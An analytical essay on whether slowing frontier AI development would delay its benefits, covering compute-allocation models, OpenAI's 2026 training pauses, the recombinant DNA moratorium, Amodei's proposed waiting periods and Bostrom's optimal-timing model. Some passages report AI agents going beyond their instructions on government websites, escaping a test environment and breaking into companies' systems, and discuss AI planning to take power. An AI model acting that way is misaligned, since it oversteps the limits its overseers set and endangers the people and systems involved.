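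This pattern is consistent with models crossing a threshold at different times for different tasks, but it doesn't prove that models were the cause. OpenAI's researchers have unusually cheap access to computing power, and they learned from one another. Harnesses also improved, and Thompson credits Opus 4.5's success mostly to its harness, Claude Code. METR's measurements can't separate the harness's contribution from the model's, because METR chooses a suitable harness for each model it tests.

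An experiment on later models shows that the model itself can matter a great deal. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make an AI training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. If this held for other work, programmers who had to wait a year for Fable 5 would lose close to half of what they could have done that year. But the pilot covered only one task, which was well suited to AI because the result is easy to measure. Nobody ran the matching test for late 2025, with programmers using the new Claude Code and an older model.

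Agents remain much less reliable in everyday work than METR's figures suggest. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They did well at checking on training runs but failed three quarters of the complex coding tasks involved in running models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that benchmark trends implied a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent reliability in September, 133 times OpenAI's own estimate for real work. That estimate would therefore be about 12 minutes. When Naam compares the same models on both measures, the gap narrows to 33-fold. Some of OpenAI's internal tasks may also be impossible, which would make the agents look worse than they are.

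Naam uses this evidence to argue against forecasts of imminent superintelligence, but it also gives software companies a reason to want better models. Companies could get most of the benefit by reorganizing around current agents if those agents could reliably do a day's work. But if agents often fail at tasks that would take a person an hour, delaying more capable models directly postpones some of the gains.

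### An enzyme system with no known function

In biology, discoveries that AI makes quickly can still take years to become useful. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. The search took about 20,000 hours of agent work, or more than two years for a single agent. As of early October, nobody knew what the system does. To find out, biologists have to make the enzymes and test them, and even a useful function might take years to turn into a tool, as it did with CRISPR.

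People also dispute how much of the discovery belongs to the AI. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the finding was essentially the same as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mestre didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. In the New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't see them.

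Both sides could be right, since two groups searching the same databases may find the same thing. But if the Copenhagen team already had the finding, biologists would have learned of it without Anthropic's agents, perhaps after a short wait for publication. A year's delay in frontier AI would then have delayed the benefit by much less than a year, a pass-through well below 1, even though the search took less than a day.

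### Benefits beyond any existing model

Defenders of speed can accept all this and reply that the largest promised benefits are far greater than those existing models can provide. No existing model can end aging, however well people use it, so the unused potential of these models is almost irrelevant to anyone hoping for the longer lives that matter so much in Bostrom's analysis. Suppose full use of existing models is worth 10 units a year, an end to aging would be worth 1,000, and a stronger model has a 5 percent chance of making it possible. The expected value of the stronger model is then 50 units a year, five times the value of fully using existing models.

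This is a correct reply to the capability overhang argument. The three mathematical results also show that such jumps happen. On November 19, better office software, however good, could not have substituted for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

A one-year delay in frontier AI might delay the end of aging by less than a year. AI has progressed fastest in work that a computer can check, and a computer can't check a treatment for aging the way it checks a proof. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the clearest acceleration in programming and mathematics, and cautions that it may not extend to work that is harder to check. To test a treatment for aging, researchers have to follow treated people for years or find an early sign that predicts how long they will live. Trials of treatments that the new model has to design would start a full year late, but studies already following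 people as they age could continue in the meantime, which may make up for some of the delay.

There may also be several smaller thresholds instead of one. An end to aging might come as separate treatments for the heart, the brain and the immune system, some of which existing models could help develop and others of which would need models far more capable than the next few. A one-year delay would then postpone some treatments by a year and others hardly at all. If no AI could end aging, people hoping for that would lose nothing from a delay.

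The unused potential of today's models also has some bearing on distant benefits, because people can use these models to get the other inputs ready. Suppose the model that could end aging arrives in 2032, but the laboratories and data it needs won't be ready until 2040. A three-year frontier delay wouldn't make patients wait any longer. If scientists used existing models to get everything ready by 2033, patients would benefit seven years sooner, but the same three-year delay would then make them wait two more years. Making good use of today's models can therefore make later frontier delays more harmful.

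### Does an early delay grow?

Another argument for speed is that each advance in AI helps produce the next, so a delay now would also delay later advances. Some defenders of this argument suggest that the loss would grow over time, like the loss from missing an early deposit in a savings account.

If AI research halts for a year and then resumes from the same point, it stays one year behind, and the delay doesn't grow. This holds even if progress is explosive, as long as its speed depends only on how capable AI already is. If capability doubles every year, for example, the 2030 model scores 4 instead of 8, and the 2035 model scores 128 instead of 256. The gap in scores grows from 4 to 128, but people still wait only one extra year for each level of capability.

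The delay shrinks if research also depends on something that keeps improving during the halt, such as the supply of chips. In Gan's scenario, an early 12-month halt causes a final delay of only 5.2 months because of new chips. How much of an early delay carries forward therefore depends partly on whether AI research is limited by ideas and code, which AI can supply, or by computing power and experiments.

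The best evidence on this comes from inside the companies. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the findings of METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's help with research probably caused most of the acceleration. It saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't check the evidence that bears most directly on bottlenecks.

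A twofold speed-up may already be close to the limit. Suppose researchers spend 60 percent of a project writing code and 40 percent waiting for experiments. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project goes 2.2 times as fast. Even instant coding would make it only 2.5 times as fast, unless AI also finds ways to learn as much from fewer experiments. The growth models with weak links have a ceiling for the same reason.

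OpenAI expects limits of this kind. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its researchers write code faster and run more experiments, but warns that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as those measures because AI research has many potential bottlenecks. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's supply of computing power had also grown, so agents don't account for all of the increase. Long adds that OpenAI thinks computing power could become more of a constraint as other obstacles ease.

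Models' limited judgment may also hold back research. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, but its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Better models may remove that obstacle, and if so, delaying them would delay the research that needs their judgment. More capable models can't, however, make chips arrive sooner in the short run.

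The measured speed-up also gives a rough estimate of how much a company delays its next model by keeping a new one out of its own research, as Amodei has promised to do for 14 days at a time. As in biology, people make some progress without the new model, so the delay is shorter than the wait. It is one week at METR's central figure of a twofold speed-up, about three days at a speed-up of 1.3, and about nine days at a speed-up of 3. These figures are too high, because researchers can still use the previous model while they wait.

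## Whether slower development could bring some benefits sooner

A slowdown could free chips, money and skilled people for other work, or prevent accidents that would cause delays, so a few benefits might arrive earlier than they would at full speed. Most of the estimates so far leave out these effects and treat a slowdown only as lost time.

### Giving customers the research chips

A frontier lab can use a chip to develop better models, to make models safer, or to serve customers. In Gan's main scenario, a lab at full speed puts 50 percent of its computing power into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. Gan measures what customers get with an index:

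services = √(model quality × customers' share × total computing power)

Model quality rises tenfold over the scenario. Because of the square root, customers need four times the computing power to get twice the value.

Gan built the model to work out who should give up computing power for extra safety research. Taking it from customers reduces their services right away. Taking it from capability research delays both better models and the point when the lab finishes its research and can give those chips to customers. If customers could then use 95 percent of the lab's computing power, they would lose about 1.7 times as much from each percentage point taken from research as from each point taken from them directly. If they could never use more than 45 percent, they would lose slightly less from a point taken from research than from a point taken directly.

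The same equations show what would happen if the lab instead gave half of its research computing power to customers, raising their share to 70 percent:

| Month | Customers' services compared with full speed |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 25% more |
| 6 | 20% more |
| 12 | 10% more |
| 15 | 2% less |
| 18 (full-speed lab has finished) | 55% less |
| 20 | 45% less |
| 23 (both labs have finished) | the same |

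Customers would be better off for more than a year, then worse off until the slower lab caught up. Over the whole period they would get about a fifth less benefit. The loss would be only about 5 percent if a lab that finished kept half its chips on research instead of passing them on. So this kind of slowdown brings forward benefits that depend on using current models more, and postpones those that depend on better models.

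Customers would probably use the extra capacity. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages because the company had too few chips. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at most 27 percent of its spending on computing went to serving paying customers in the first half of 2026. The rest went to research, internal use and free users. Raising the paying customers' share from 27 percent by 25 percentage points would give them 39 percent more services at first. Some pacing proposals would shift even more. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example in which the customer share rises from 19 to 51 percent.

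But more chips help only where computing power is scarce. The Kenyan clinics already paid 4 cents per patient for their model, but they lacked officers who acted on its advice. Frontier labs may also have relatively few chips to give up, since Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI. If the labs had 40 percent of it and used 60 percent of that for capability research, halving that research would free 12 percent of the world's total.

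### Would the chips still arrive?

Defenders of speed can reply that the race attracts the money that buys the chips. According to a SpaceX stock-market filing quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for space in SpaceX's data centers, though either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice. Epoch AI describes another deal, in which a special-purpose company borrows money to buy chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years, and repays the debt with Anthropic's payments. If investors expected a slowdown to hurt Anthropic's revenue, they might refuse to finance the next such deal, which would leave fewer chips to serve customers.

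Existing chips wouldn't disappear. If Anthropic stopped paying, the lenders could take the leased ones and rent them to somebody else, perhaps more cheaply. The danger is that fewer new chips would be bought, which could quickly become serious because the lab's computing power in Gan's scenario doubles every six months. If the lab gave customers 70 percent of its chips instead of 45 but stopped adding new ones, customers would have fewer chips than at full speed in under four months. If its computing power kept growing but took a year to double, they would have fewer in under eight months. Labs commit to most of their computing power years ahead, so the shortfall would probably start later, but a long slowdown could easily turn customers' gain into a loss.

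Competition at the frontier also lowers prices. *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* (Martindale, 2026) describes how rival models have pushed companies to cut prices. *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (Martindale, 2026) reports that by September, mid-tier models delivered 90 percent of the capability of the best ones at one-sixth of the cost. A slowdown could intensify this price competition, because companies that can't offer a better model have to offer a cheaper one. But a slowdown could also weaken it, because developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, and the small models would gain less from this training if the larger ones stopped improving.

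### A pause aimed only at AI that improves AI

Some critics of the AI race propose a narrower slowdown, which would ban work only on AI that does AI research, designs chips or plans over long periods in ways that could help it take power. A model's skills depend heavily on the data and practice tasks that developers pay for, and the labs now spend a great deal on tasks that teach AI research. The critics argue that under a targeted pause, the labs would spend that money on biology, materials science or mathematics instead. They add that if development continued at full speed and recursive self-improvement began, the labs would outbid everyone else for chips, which might leave scientists with very little computing power.

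One version of the argument includes a guess that focusing a frontier model's whole training budget on biology would improve its ability there 10- to 100-fold. Ability doesn't rise in proportion to effort, though that range is plausible for the increase in effort itself. If a lab devotes 2 percent of training to biology, devoting all of it means 50 times as much. In the scaling laws that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, training a language model with 50 times as much computing power reduced its prediction error by only about 18 percent. A drop of that size can matter a lot in practice, but nobody has shown that it makes a model 10 times as useful to a biologist.

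AlphaFold is the best example in favor of specialization. DeepMind trained the 2020 version in under two weeks with a tiny fraction of the computing power that frontier models use, and no chatbot could do what it did. But because AlphaFold needed so little computing power, a shortage of chips can't have held it back. It depended much more on about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had worked out over decades, and redirecting chips from frontier models wouldn't produce more of those structures.

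Other cases favor general models. In 2023, Bloomberg trained a language model on text that was half financial, and GPT-4 soon beat it on several tests of financial language. But GPT-4 was trained with far more computing power, so the comparison doesn't show how well a specialized model would do with the same amount. The mathematical proofs of November 2026 also came from general models, and practice writing code may have helped them write proofs in Lean. If skills carry over between fields like this, a ban on AI research tasks would slow progress in biology too.

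The critics concede that their pause would eventually leave other fields behind where they would have been, because AI would gain capabilities more slowly without self-improvement. Suppose, for example, that at full speed AI's usefulness to biologists doubles every year, while under a targeted pause it quadruples at once, then doubles every two years. AI would be more useful under the pause for the first four years, until it was 16 times as useful as today. A treatment that needs AI 10 times as useful as today's would come eight months sooner under the pause, but one that needs AI 100 times as useful would come more than two and a half years later. The evidence on specialization makes a smaller initial jump more likely, and full-speed development would then overtake the pause sooner.

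The critics also admit that a targeted pause would be hard to enforce. Inspectors can count chips and see data centers, so a limit on total computing power is fairly easy to check. Under a targeted pause, they would have to continuously monitor what goes into every large training run. Companies could argue that practice in AI research makes a model better at biology, and might end up with a model that can improve itself anyway. But they would have less reason to cheat than under a total ban, because they could still make money from everything else.

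### Setbacks that a steadier pace might avoid

A lab that rushes may also have to stop more often. In August 2026, OpenAI paused and slowed work on its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). In late September, it stopped training its latest models for the second time in three months, after a review of incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI said it expected to have to pause again.

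Days later, OpenAI abandoned a model it had planned to release in October, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI said the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), written for the research group Forethought, estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Parrack compares AI development to a long race, in which runners who pace themselves may finish sooner than those who sprint. The writer Venkatesh Rao makes a similar case in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026).

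Whether this works depends on how many setbacks a slower lab would avoid. Suppose a lab at full speed loses 60 days a year to them. A lab at 90 percent of full speed would end the year more than three weeks ahead of it if it avoided every setback, but about four days behind if it avoided only half. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so the slower lab would need only 81 percent of its research chips and could give the rest to customers or safety research.

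Parrack doesn't show that working more slowly would have prevented OpenAI's setbacks. The company might have prevented the escape that led to its July pause by securing its test environment better, without slowing its research. A slower lab with the same poor containment could have had the same accident a few weeks later. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's first pause made its agents safer, because the incidents that led to its second pause also dated from the summer.

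OpenAI's setbacks probably delayed the benefits of AI less than they delayed OpenAI, because its rivals kept working and people kept using its existing models. By mid-November, researchers were already testing a successor to the abandoned model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so customers probably waited only a few weeks longer for an improved Astra. Avoiding such setbacks would help patients or businesses most if the setbacks would otherwise affect every leading lab at once.

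### Waiting for the next version

Rapid progress can make buyers delay adopting existing technology. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued in *On Technological Expectations* (1976) that a company may sensibly postpone adopting a profitable technology if it expects a much better version soon. It may also adopt the technology in a form that leaves room for later changes.

Suppose a clinic looks ten years ahead. Software costs $100,000 to install, and the current version would save $30,000 a year. A better version will save $50,000 a year but needs a new installation. The clinic's net gain depends on when the better version comes:

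| Clinic's choice | Better version in 1 year | Better version in 4 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Install now and keep it | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Install now and replace it later | $280,000 | $220,000 |
| Wait for the better version | $350,000 | $200,000 |

If the better version is a year away, the clinic waits. If it is four years away, the clinic installs the current version today, so slower development brings the first benefits a year sooner. But the clinic is worse off overall, because its best option is worth $220,000 instead of $350,000. A buyer who chooses well can't gain from a longer wait for something better, since it could always have bought the current version today.

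Slower development can still help people whose interests the clinic doesn't consider. If either version were also worth $150,000 a year to patients, they would gain more from the extra year of use than the $130,000 the clinic would lose. Other clinics might also learn from an early adopter's mistakes. Buyers also sometimes choose badly, and a clinic that expects the better version too soon may keep waiting year after year.

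The evidence that this happens with AI is weak. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes companies worried about their AI spending. In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, 40 percent reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10 percent. Companies with results like these may hold back because AI seems poor value today, not because they expect a better model next year. A more direct test would check whether hesitant buyers signed up for existing models after OpenAI cancelled its October release.

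Buyers also have less reason to wait for a better AI model than for a better machine. A company that uses a model over the internet can often switch to a newer one by changing a setting, and Microsoft's harness, which runs models from several companies, allows the kind of flexible adoption that Rosenberg described. Waiting makes more sense for a hospital that has to test each model and retrain its staff before using it. Slower development might lead such hospitals to adopt AI sooner, but it probably wouldn't have that effect on programmers or office workers.

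### Accidents and public trust

An accident in a new field can hold back work that had nothing to do with it. In 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The FDA halted the university's other gene therapy trials, and the field lost much of its support. The agency didn't approve its first gene therapies until 2017. Nobody knows how many of those 18 years resulted from the accident, because much of the wait came from the need for safer ways to deliver genes.

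Something similar could happen with AI. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to try to control the pace of AI before long, perhaps because accidents and misuse continue. He warns that policymakers will adopt a flawed method if nobody has developed a good one by then. If a modest slowdown now prevented an accident, it might also prevent a much harsher reaction.

Suppose pacing delays a harmless use of AI by two months, while a serious accident would lead regulators to block that use for three years. Pacing then makes the use available sooner on average if it lowers the chance of such an accident by more than about 6 percentage points. Nobody knows whether pacing would lower the chance that much. So far, accidents have led to few restrictions in the United States. After OpenAI's accidents, President Trump told reporters that the country would not be "putting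 on brakes", Condon reported.

Measures that slow AI to prevent accidents can also restrict beneficial work, as Anthropic's block on biology questions in Claude Fable 5 did. A limit on computing power would apply to both a biology model and a self-improving model, unless the rule made an exception that inspectors could check. Leicht favors pacing partly because it can be adjusted, and thinks halting AI and resuming later from a worse position would be a blunder.

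### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Scientists have slowed a promising technology before. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers worldwide to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The group feared that such experiments might create bacteria with new toxins, resistance to antibiotics or genes from cancer viruses. The moratorium lasted about seven months, until scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed in February 1975 to resume most of the work, with stricter safety rules for more dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued official guidelines in June 1976.

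The first medicine from this technology was human insulin. Scientists at Genentech and the City of Hope hospital got bacteria to make it in 1978, and the FDA approved it in October 1982, eight years after the moratorium began. Human growth hormone followed in 1985.

The moratorium probably delayed insulin by less than seven months. The successful team built the insulin gene chemically, which required faster methods of making DNA, and chemists could work on those throughout the moratorium. Fast methods of reading DNA, which scientists used to check their work, only became available in 1977. The date model treats both as parallel lags, which could absorb some of the delay.

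The guidelines that followed may have mattered more. A rival team from Harvard wanted to use the natural human gene, which the guidelines allowed only in a laboratory with the highest level of containment. In 1978 the team flew to a British military laboratory that met this requirement, but the experiment failed because rat DNA had contaminated the samples. The winning team used a synthetic gene, which was exempt from the strictest rules. So a broad rule obstructed useful work, but patients may have lost little because it didn't stop the other team.

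It is harder to tell whether the scientists' caution brought any medicine sooner. Congress considered several bills to regulate the research in 1977 and passed none, and the National Institutes of Health began to relax its guidelines soon afterward. That fits the idea that early restraint earned trust. But by calling for a moratorium, the scientists also told the public that the experiments might be dangerous. In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months, even though scientists had already adopted safety rules.

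Nobody can know when insulin would have arrived without the 1970s moratorium. The dangers also turned out to be much smaller than Berg and his colleagues had feared, so the moratorium may not have prevented any accident. AI agents, by contrast, have already broken into companies' systems.

A slowdown in AI would also be harder to arrange than the geneticists' was. *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety* (Fountain, 2026) describes the obstacle for AI leaders as a collective action problem, because no one wants to slow down unless everyone does. In 1974, hardly any company depended on recombinant DNA for its income, and the scientists lost little except time by delaying a few months. AI companies have committed billions of dollars in the expectation that their models will keep improving, so even a short slowdown could reduce the investment that pays for their customers' chips.

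## What the slowdowns proposed in 2026 would cost

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that slowing down could greatly reduce the danger from AI if it allowed "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities. He wanted outside evaluators in each company, common limits among democratic countries, and talks with authoritarian ones, but he didn't say how much development should slow. His November essay does give numbers, in days and weeks.

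### From waiting periods to a pause

Amodei wants a US law that would make companies wait before using a new model to build better ones. In the passage Häggström quotes, the wait would apply to models with significantly greater capabilities and last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, but a government agency could make it much longer. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI* that the law would cover only companies at or near the frontier.

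Anthropic's own version is a 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) describes the difference as a sign of how hard it is to balance safety against investor pressure. During the wait, Anthropic's staff may still use the new model for safety and security work. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and may lengthen it.

Anthropic has also postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model. The delay will last at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Amodei's announcement, which StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The company wants the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it pursues the goals its developers intend. Separately, Anthropic has stopped general releases of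 new frontier models until it has better classifiers, the programs that detect attempted misuse, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

The AI Futures Project considers these steps far too small. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the US lead over China is much shorter than that. The group therefore wants a pause followed by an international slowdown. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, the group would have the US resume development, but as slowly as possible without losing. Gan lists milder options from the same group. One would let researchers use only models at least nine months old, a longer version of Amodei's wait. Another is a temporary pause during which a lab uses all its computing power to serve customers.

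Some supporters of pacing want a much milder slowdown. *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Dean Ball, who signed the employees' statement, as saying that most signatories he knows want to slow development temporarily, to a pace still much faster than today's.

### Limits on research and limits on release

Making a lab wait before it uses a new model for AI research delays benefits for different people than making it wait before release. Suppose a lab trains a model that could help chemists design a catalyst. If the lab may not use it for AI research for 90 days, the chemists lose nothing, because they can start as soon as the lab releases it. But people who need the model's successors will have to wait longer for them.

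If the lab instead has to wait 90 days to release the model, the chemists wait until May 30. But the lab can spend those months using the model to build the next one, so frontier development isn't delayed. A limit on release is therefore worse for anyone who could use the new model now, and it does nothing to slow recursive self-improvement. The reason to limit release is the danger of misuse. Anthropic's halt to general releases has no end date, so it could easily harm the company's customers more than the 14-day research wait does.

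Safety research may be hard to separate from other research. A program that finds faults in a model's reasoning could help one team make the model more honest and another make it better at physics. If Anthropic treated all such work as safety research, its wait would delay frontier development less.

### How late the frontier would be

During a waiting period, researchers can keep working with the best model they are still allowed to use, which is only a little weaker than the new one, but they lose some time with each new model. Lifland reports the AI Futures Project's estimates of the combined effect. A 60-to-90-day wait for every improvement, starting in January 2027, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. With a 14-day wait, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks. These are the middle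 values of wide ranges.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. They use the AI Futures Project's latest model, so their figures do not independently support that group's own figures.

Häggström makes a rougher calculation. If Anthropic needs six more generations of Claude to reach the point where it can no longer stop the AI, and makes no progress during the 14-day waits, the total delay is 6 × 14 = 84 days. He rightly calls this optimistic, since research would continue during the waits. He finds even 84 days absurdly short, so 37 days would hardly reassure him.

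Longer waits may delay the frontier by less than their own length. In Gan's scenario, researchers would have to work with models 21 months old to delay the frontier by one year. Doubling the wait gives roughly the right frontier delay for Gould and Bostock's 60 days, but it is not a safe rule for other lengths.

The six-week delay in pretraining matters least. Lifland estimates that it would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days, and suspects that this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so it will have better methods when pretraining starts. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He may be right about the race, because a delay can lose a company its lead without slowing the frontier much. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished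 pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the company would have lost little or no time.

| Measure | What stops | Estimated frontier delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60-to-90-day research wait | Using a new model to improve its successors | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day research wait | The same, for two weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Six-week pretraining delay | Training of Anthropic's next model | 2 to 3 days |
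| Halt to general releases | Public access to Anthropic's new models | None directly |
| Pause, then slow development | Work on more capable models | Many years |

The estimates for the research waits apply to the automation of white-collar work. If Anthropic alone waits, its rivals will continue, so frontier AI development will probably be delayed by less than four weeks.

Forecasts of when AI will reach these levels have recently shifted by more than a 90-day wait would delay it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues report that Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected rapid progress soonest among them, had given even odds that AI would replace the best human AI researchers before 2029. By November, all of them thought this would probably happen in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed it down. Even with a two-month delay, it would come much sooner than Kokotajlo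 had expected. People waiting for a cure would still lose something, because their loss depends on when the cure would have come without the slowdown, not on earlier forecasts.

### What customers would lose

Gan has estimated how much an AI company's customers would lose from pacing. The estimate uses service value, the sum over five years of a monthly index of customers' services. The index rises with model quality and customers' computing power. Gan discounts later months at 3 percent a year, and service value is not measured in money.

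The estimate is for a much stricter policy than a waiting period. Under this policy, a lab puts all its computing power into safety research for a year. It then does the development it would have done at full speed, a year late, and uses every spare chip for safety. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose all the service value of the first two years, but only 13 percent over five years. The probability of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed in Gan's main scenario.

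That 13 percent figure applies if safety research is only about 0.7 times as productive as in the main scenario. If it is as productive as in the main scenario, the lab can meet the same limits on risk and delay by spending 7.5 months on safety research before resuming development, and customers lose only 4.1 percent of the five-year value.

Thirty months without service can remove so little of the five-year value because the estimate assumes that computing power doubles every six months. After five years the lab has 1,024 times as much as it started with, and by Gan's formula more than half of the five-year value comes in the fifth year. If chips arrived more slowly, the lost months would make up a larger share of the total. The estimate also leaves out customers who would go bankrupt or switch to a rival during such a long break.

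Service value is a poor measure of what the rest of society would lose. If a drug company uses AI to find a cure, the index counts the quality and amount of AI the company used, but not the extra years patients live.

### The surgery analogy

The strongest argument against delay is that people would die because of it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people alive today should want superintelligent AI to be launched, given that it might kill everyone. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation might kill the patient, but the disease will kill them without it, and waiting for a more skillful surgeon means living with the disease for longer. Bostrom is responding to critics who compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person takes a pointless risk.

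He begins with a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, he assumes that the average person has 40 years left. With it, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death near that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. People would then live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it increases life expectancy when

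(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 percent, but that limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

Next, Bostrom lets people wait while safety research makes the launch less dangerous. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after it (1/1,400), p₀ the probability of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and r the continuous rate at which that probability falls. People can expect the most years of life if they wait

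t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

years, or not at all if the formula gives a negative number. For example:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait if the risk starts at 5% | at 20% | at 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | none | none | none |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The falls are relative, so a 10 percent fall takes a risk of 20 percent to 18 percent. People gain little by waiting if safety research barely lowers the risk, and a short wait is enough if it lowers the risk very fast. Bostrom also tries versions in which people care less about the distant future, are reluctant to risk their lives, or enjoy a better life after the launch. These changes affect how long it is best to wait, but the best wait is rarely very long unless the initial risk is very high.

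In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest just after superintelligence becomes possible, when researchers can study the real system. He finds that it is then often best to reach that point quickly and pause for months or a few years before full deployment. The AI Futures Project's call for an immediate pause conflicts with this advice. Amodei's waiting periods fit the advice a little better because they start once a model exists, but they are shorter than most of the pauses in Bostrom's results and don't hold back deployment.

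### If cures come long after the launch

In Bostrom's equations, the death rate drops on the day of a successful launch of superintelligence. Elsewhere in the paper, he expects AI systems just below that level to reduce deaths slowly, because new treatments need clinical trials and time to spread. Superintelligence might shorten both, but probably not to a single day.

Adding a lag to his model hardly changes the best wait if the lag is serial, meaning that launching a year later still makes the treatments a year late. Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, so the best wait without a lag is 8 months. If it then takes 20 years after the launch to develop, test and distribute the treatments, and the death rate stays at 1/40 until then, a successful launch gives people an average of 865 more years instead of 1,400, and the best wait is 10 months.

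A parallel lag changes how long it is best to wait. Suppose the treatments can't arrive for ten years, regardless of when the launch happens, because they depend on long-running studies and on factories already under construction. Launching before then would save nobody and would expose everyone to a greater risk. The best wait is therefore ten years, by which time the risk has fallen to 7 percent.

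The effect is similar if delaying a launch by a year postpones treatments by less than a year. For example, if treatments would arrive ten years after a launch today, and each year of waiting postponed them by 0.3 years, the best wait would be almost 11 years.

| When the treatments arrive | Best wait |
| --- | --- |
| On the day of the launch (Bostrom's assumption) | 8 months |
| 20 years after the launch | 10 months |
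| In ten years, if the launch has happened by then | 10 years |
| In ten years, plus 0.3 years per year of waiting | almost 11 years |

These variations count only longer life as a benefit. If superintelligence also made people much happier or richer immediately, they would have a reason to launch it before the treatments were ready. Superintelligence might also help finish the studies and factories sooner, in which case delaying its launch would delay the treatments.

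The model also exaggerates the harm of short waits. It uses a death rate of 1/40, or 2.5 percent of people a year, but the 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites elsewhere in the paper are only about 0.75 percent a year of a world population of 8.3 billion. The model spreads deaths evenly over time, while most people now alive will die decades from now. With the actual death rate, the best wait in the first row of the table would be several years instead of 8 months.

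### Giving up, or pausing badly

Häggström objects to comparing a slowdown only with full speed, pointing out that Anthropic could also abandon the project. He thinks Amodei's plan will probably end with AI killing everyone, and that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever their competitors do.

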